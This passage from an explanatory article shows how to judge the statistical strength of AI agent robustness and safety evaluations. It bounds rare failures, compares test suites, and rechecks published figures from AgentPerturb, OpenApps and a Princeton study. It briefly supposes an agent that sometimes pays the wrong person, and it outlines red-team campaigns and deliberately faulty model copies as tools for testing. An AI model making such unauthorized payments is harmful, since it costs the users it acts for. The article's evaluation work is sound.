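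The stricter rule has low power. If B has no drop under any variant and each test has 80% power, 12 independent tests would all pass only 7% of the time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify handles this when deciding whether to release a product change. Spotify leaves the significance level of the non-inferiority tests unchanged and instead corrects the permitted chance of missing a good change.

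The developer can make a simple correction by dividing the 20% chance of a miss by 12, so each test needs 98.3% power. The standard error for each variant's drop then has to be about 1.3 points instead of 2.0. If rollouts are independent, this takes about 2,400 rollouts for each variant and 2,400 for the clean condition, or about 31,000 in total. A weaker claim about the average drop for each of four variant types would take about 9,100 rollouts in total.

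*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions relaxing the significance level of each test as another way to gain power. This is risky if 11 variants are harmless and easily pass, because the chance of a false claim then depends entirely on the twelfth. If the developer relaxes each test to 10%, that chance can reach 10%.

Even if all 12 tests pass, the claim covers only those 12 variants.

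### Bounding rare, serious failures

A five-point margin is useless if the agent occasionally pays a stranger, since even one such failure in 100 rollouts may be unacceptable. Failures this rare may not occur in the test at all, but a clean record still sets an upper limit on their rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

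p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in 600 independent rollouts therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 rollouts without a failure, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one failure occurs, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, suggests dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ as a rough correction when rollouts share tasks, as the developer's 600 do, where m is the number of rollouts per task and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task. With 12 rollouts per task and a correlation of 0.1, the 600 rollouts count as about 286 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.5% to about 1%. The limit could rise further because the tasks share the same 12 variants.

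Repeated attempts can also make it unclear what a reported rate means. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that ever produced a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

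### Comparing two agents or bounding one

"B makes fewer serious mistakes than A" and "B makes serious mistakes less than 1% of the time" need tests of very different sizes. Kaur calculated what eight AI safety test suites could establish at their current sizes. The table shows four of them. The third column gives the power to detect a difference between two models with failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. The last column gives the upper limit on a single model's failure rate if the test finds no failures.

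| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 0.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% |

These figures depend on the number of prompts and the assumed failure rates, so they don't rank the suites by quality. The suites also differ in design. XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions.

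Halving a 1% failure rate is hard to detect because both models fail so rarely. With 520 prompts each, one model would average about five failures and the other between two and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kaur calculates that 80% power requires about 3,679 prompts per model for a one-sided test at the 5% level and 4,670 for a two-sided test.

Showing that one model's failure rate is below a fixed limit takes less data than comparing two models. If a model has no failures on 299 prompts, the tester can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more. But a model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 22% of the time, so a larger test that permits a few failures is more practical. With about 2,000 prompts, the tester would have roughly an 80% chance of showing that this model's rate is below 1%. Comparing two models takes about 7,400 prompts in total.

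A customer deciding whether to use agent B may need only a limit on its failure rate. To claim that training reduced serious failures, the developer needs to compare B with agent A, because B could meet the limit even if A was equally safe.

For extremely rare failures, even a bound may need more ordinary rollouts than anyone can run. Kaur argues that testers should then use methods that are good at provoking the failure. In an illustrative calculation, an expert's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, while an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure. The tester has to check that the method works on a model known to have the fault. For payments to strangers, the developer could train a copy of B to confuse contacts with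 similar names and run it under the planned variants. If the faulty copy also makes no wrong payments, B's clean record is weak evidence that it doesn't have the same fault.

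## Checking published robustness results

Readers of a published robustness study rarely have the raw data, but they can often check its main claims using the reported scores and sample sizes. The three studies here changed the information agents receive, the apps they use, and the tools and instructions they work with. A dagger (†) marks figures not reported in the studies but calculated from their published numbers.

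### AgentPerturb: incomplete, cluttered or wrong information

*AgentPerturb* measures how much performance agents lose when their inputs are flawed. A language model edits one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from an earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. Each edit removes something the agent needs, adds something irrelevant, or introduces an error, so there are 12 combinations of input and edit type. The language model writes new edits for each task, and all ten tested models receive them in the same harness.

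In one task, the agent has to calculate the value an acquisition adds, which is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The variant deletes the 17.1 from the agent's notes, but the figure still appears twice in a slide deck the agent can open. The agent didn't look for it and answered 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million.

The tasks come from two benchmarks, 25 from each. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and legal work and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers work across several software applications and scores each attempt as pass or fail. Each model made one attempt at every clean task and one at every variant, so 25 clean attempts serve as the baseline for 300 attempts at variants. The average score fell from 70.3% to 55.0% on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0% to 18.4% on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. Averaging the ten models' relative losses on Toolathlon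 instead gives a higher figure, 29.9%†, because models with low clean scores tended to lose a larger share.

**The clean baseline.** A model that passes 8 of 25 clean tasks has a success rate of 32%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 17% to 52%† for tasks in general. Much of that uncertainty cancels out when the drop is calculated, because the variants use the same tasks, but luck in the single clean attempt does not. The table shows how much one clean result matters on Toolathlon.

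| Model | Clean passes† | Score under variants | Reported relative loss | Loss with one clean pass fewer† | Loss with one more† |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 25 | 28.3% | 11.6% | −1% | 21% |
| Kimi-K3 | 8 of 25 | 23.0% | 28.1% | 18% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 of 25 | 7.1% | 40.8% | 11% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 7.1% | 55.6% | 41% | 65% |

*AgentPerturb* describes GLM-5.2 as the least robust model on Toolathlon, but GLM-5.2 ranks below Qwen3.8-Max only because it passed one more clean task. The two models have the same score under variants. Kimi-K3 is the most robust model on APEX-Agents, with a loss of 2.5%. One more clean pass would have raised its loss to 11%† and put it behind two other models.

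A single model's drop can also be luck. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed seven clean Toolathlon tasks, and the paper reports 20 failures on the 84 variants of those tasks, a pass rate of about 76%†. A model with a 76% chance of passing each clean task would still pass all seven 15% of the time†.

The smallest drop the design can detect depends on the rollout noise, which can't be measured from one attempt per task. With the rollout variance of 0.06 estimated earlier for a coding agent, a model's true drop would have to be about 14 points† for 80% power, and the largest drop on Toolathlon is 9 points. That variance may be too high for these models. It would give the ten drops on Toolathlon a standard deviation of about 5 points†, but theirs is only 1.9†, perhaps because most of the tasks are too hard for these models to pass even occasionally. Three more attempts at each clean task would settle whether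 the noise is lower, and would add only 75 rollouts to the 325 for each model and benchmark.

**The average drop.** Success fell in all 20 comparisons, ten on each benchmark. The average drop on Toolathlon is 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.6† even at the higher noise level. On APEX-Agents it is 15.3 points, with a standard error of 3.9† based on the differences between models. These changes therefore reduce average success on the tasks tested. The conclusion is less secure for other tasks, partly because the 25 Toolathlon tasks are the only ones, out of 79, for which all the runs finished within the computing budget.

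Two published figures need checking against the raw data. GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score on Toolathlon is 34.0%, but 25 pass-or-fail attempts can only give multiples of 4%. A score of 17 out of 50 would fit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on APEX-Agents fell from 88% to 47%. A loss of 41 points over 300 rollouts equals 123 complete failures†, yet the researchers list only ten cases in which this model passed the clean task and failed a variant. Partial credit might explain the gap, but eight of the ten clean scores on APEX-Agents are multiples of 4%, which suggests that most tasks were scored all or nothing.

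The comparison of the 12 variant types uses only five models, so each type has 125 rollouts per benchmark. On APEX-Agents, errors in the procedures did the most damage, but only slightly more than several other types. Even with the lower noise estimate of 0.06, the design could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points† or more between two types chosen in advance, so the ranking of the most damaging types is weak evidence of which one is worst. The paper sensibly describes the damage on APEX-Agents as broad.

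On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request hurt performance far more than any other change. This result is more convincing, but it may show that agents don't ask questions, since an agent missing essential information may have to ask a simulated user for it. A second language model also judged whether each variant was still solvable, whereas Tran and colleagues required that a person could finish the task in their app-swapping test.

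A claim about tool descriptions rests on very few rollouts. According to the main text, rewriting a description causes a drop about four times as large as adding or removing a tool does. For one model, the net loss was four passes in 19 rollouts for rewriting a description, one in 19 for removing a tool, and one in 23 for adding one†. The difference between four in 19 and one in 19 has a p-value of about 0.34†. An appendix correctly describes these comparisons as descriptive.

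*AgentPerturb* also concludes that sensitivity depends more on which input changes than on how it changes. The damage to individual tasks correlates at 0.45 on average between two variant types that alter the same input, and at 0.37 between two that make the same kind of change. The researchers resampled whole tasks, the right method for shared tasks, and got an interval for the difference of 0.00 to 0.15 after rounding. They report that it excludes zero, but it does so only barely, and the difference is small.

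The paper says the ten models' rankings on the two benchmarks are almost independent. The published losses have a rank correlation of 0.05†, but with only ten models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7†, so the rankings could still agree substantially.

To test whether more capable models are more robust, the researchers compared each model's losses with its score on a general capability index. The correlations on the two benchmarks are about 0.30 and 0.37†, each with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.8†, and neither is significant. A test with ten models can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.8† or stronger, so the question is still open. The paper also reports that the three most capable models lose less than half as much as the others. But the fourth, Qwen3.8-Max, is only two points behind the third on the index. If the top group includes it, that group loses about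 two-thirds as much as the rest†.

The researchers also read the reasoning in 30 failed rollouts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. This is useful evidence about how this agent fails, but it can't show whether voicing doubt helps an agent recover, because the sample contains no successful rollouts.

### OpenApps: the same tasks in eight versions

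Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) tested in *OpenApps* whether success rates vary more across versions of an app than within one version. They built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, whose appearance and content come from editable text files. The system can generate thousands of versions, but the main test uses eight: the default, three that change the appearance (a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a hard-to-read font) and four that change the content (German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions and adversarial descriptions).

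Seven agents attempted 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. The paper mentions three random seeds per task and more than 10,000 rollouts. Three attempts at every combination would make only 2,520† rollouts, which means many combinations must have had more than three. The published percentages suggest that the number varied.

According to the abstract, Kimi-VL's average success across all tasks ranges from 63% to 4% depending on the version. But the figure with those numbers leaves out tasks the agent never completed in any version. Over all 15 tasks, the range is 29% to 2%. That is still more than a tenfold difference, but the drop is 27 points† instead of 59.

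Ullrich and colleagues compare the standard deviation of results within a version with the standard deviation over all versions together. For three agents, the overall standard deviation is more than twice the within-version one. Small samples can produce much of that difference. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task in each of eight versions and makes three attempts per version. In most versions it fails all three, so the standard deviation there is zero. The within-version standard deviation averages 0.16†, while the standard deviation of all 24 attempts is typically 0.28†, or 1.8 times as large. With eight attempts per version, the ratio falls to about 1.3†.

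A better check compares the eight version averages with the noise that rollouts could produce. If an agent's average success rate is p and each version has 45 rollouts (15 tasks, three attempts each), the standard error of a version's average due to rollout noise is at most √(p(1 − p)/45). The paper reports results by version for six models.

| Model | Lowest and highest version average | Standard deviation across versions† | Most that rollout noise would give† |
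|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% and 84% | 2.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69% and 82% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points |
| UI-TARS | 5% and 43% | 14.3 points | 6.8 points |
| Kimi-VL | 2% and 29% | 10.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2% and 23% | 7.0 points | 4.2 points |
| LLaVA | 0% and 4% | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |

The spread is larger than noise can easily explain for UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. Even for Qwen2.5-VL, chance would produce a spread this large less than 1% of the time†. The main conclusion therefore holds for these three agents on the tasks tested. For GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, the two most successful agents, the version averages give no good evidence that the version matters. With only 45 rollouts per version, a difference between two versions might have to be as large as 24 points† to be detected reliably at their success rates. LLaVA completes too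 few tasks to show whether the version matters.

The clearest result for a single version comes from UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots. It averages 41% in the default version and 5% with the dark theme. The gap is about 4.5 standard errors†, so it remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 42 comparisons (seven changed versions against the default, for each of six models).

In a further experiment on a 1920 × 1080 screen, UI-TARS succeeded 6% of the time with the dark theme and 69% with the default. On a 1280 × 720 screen, the figures were 61% and 63%. The failure therefore seems to require both the dark theme and the larger screen. A test on only the smaller screen would have suggested that the dark theme was harmless.

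The conclusion that German text significantly improves performance for some models has much weaker support. Claude 4 Sonnet improved the most, from 75% to 82%, but the standard error of that difference could be as large as 8.6 points†.

Results for single tasks are weaker still, because the paper picks out the task with the largest fluctuation for each agent. For Claude 4 Sonnet, that task is forwarding a message. The paper gives three different ranges for its success rate: 20% to 75% in the text, 20% to 100% in a list of all versions, and 0% to 100% in a list of the largest fluctuations. The average over the listed versions is 47%†. If that were the true rate in every version, five attempts in each of eight versions would still typically produce a range of about 64 percentage points†.

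### The Princeton study: faults, format changes and rewording

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measured how much of an agent's accuracy survives three kinds of change. They tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and on airline tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26. The protocol was as follows:

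- **Clean condition.** Five runs of every task, with the temperature at zero for models that allow it.
- **Faults.** Errors in tool calls, logins and connections to outside services, injected with a probability of 20%.
- **Environment.** Changes to the names and formats used by the tools, such as different date formats, at a setting the researchers call medium intensity.
- **Rewording.** Five paraphrases of each instruction, written by GPT-4o.

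Each robustness score is the clamped ratio described earlier, which can't exceed 1. The error bars extend one standard error in each direction. If two error bars of equal length just touch, the difference between the two agents' scores has a p-value of 0.16†, so a small gap between the bars is weak evidence of a real difference.

Readers can count how many agents reach the maximum score using two public results pages. Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents in total, and its *Robustness on GAIA* lists 12.

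| Change | τ-bench: 1.00 | τ-bench: 0.95 or more | GAIA: 1.00 | GAIA: 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 7 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Environment | 9 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Rewording | 1 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

If faults made no difference to any agent, about half the measured ratios would exceed 1 by chance and be capped at 1.00. On τ-bench†, that would be six or seven of the 13 agents, and seven scored 1.00. The fault scores identify one weak agent, at 0.81, but provide little information about the other 12. Either agents cope well with faults or the injected faults were too mild to matter, and we can't tell which from these scores. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

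Rewording clearly lowers accuracy. Only one of the 25 scores reaches 1.00, whereas about 12 would if rewording had no effect†. The design is also stronger here because every task has its own five paraphrases, so one badly chosen phrase can't affect the whole test. A paraphrase that accidentally drops a detail would still count against the agent.

The study concludes that models handle technical failures well but remain vulnerable to superficial changes in wording. This conclusion applies only to the fault rates and degrees of rewording it tested. There is no way to tell whether a 20% chance of a fault is a bigger change than a paraphrase, and more frequent faults might reverse the comparison.

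**Which agents can be told apart.** The pages rank agents by the average of their three scores. On τ-bench, the averages range from 0.85 to 0.99. The first and last agents are about 2.3 standard errors apart†, assuming five runs per task in every condition and a rollout variance of 0.06. Thirteen agents make 78 pairs, so a reader who compares any two needs a gap of about 3.4 standard errors†. By that standard, even these two agents can't be reliably distinguished with 26 tasks.

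GAIA has more than six times as many tasks. Its top and bottom agents score 0.98 and 0.72, more than seven standard errors apart†. Even with the largest possible rollout noise, the gap would be about four standard errors†. The top five agents score between 0.95 and 0.98, a range of only about one standard error†. The results on GAIA therefore separate robust agents from fragile ones, but they don't show which agent is the most robust. These comparisons cover the tasks tested, and the uncertainty would be greater for new tasks.

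### Questions to ask about a robustness table

- **How many clean rollouts is each drop based on?** GLM-5.2 ranks last on Toolathlon because of one extra clean pass. Rabanser and colleagues ran every clean task five times.
- **Does the average include every task?** Kimi-VL's best score in OpenApps falls from 63% to 29% when it does.
- **Is the spread across variants larger than rollout noise would produce?** In OpenApps it clearly is for three of six models.
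- **How many agents have the maximum score?** With seven of 13 at 1.00, the fault score on τ-bench can't rank the best agents.
- **Did the researchers pick the result because it was extreme?** OpenApps highlights the most variable of 15 tasks for each agent.
- **How many comparisons did they make?** AgentPerturb compares rollout lengths in 28 ways and finds two p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would give about 1.4†. The paper treats neither as strong evidence.
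- **Could the study have found the effect that it didn't find?** Ten models are too few to settle whether capability and robustness go together.
- **Were the tasks and variants sound?** The Princeton study dropped 24 airline tasks with known errors. AgentPerturb relied largely on a language model to check that its variants were solvable.
- **Did all the agents use the same harness?** AgentPerturb ran all ten models in one, so the harness can't explain the differences between them.
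- **Do the printed numbers agree with each other?** A score of 34.0% can't come from 25 pass-or-fail attempts, and OpenApps gives three different ranges for the same agent and task.
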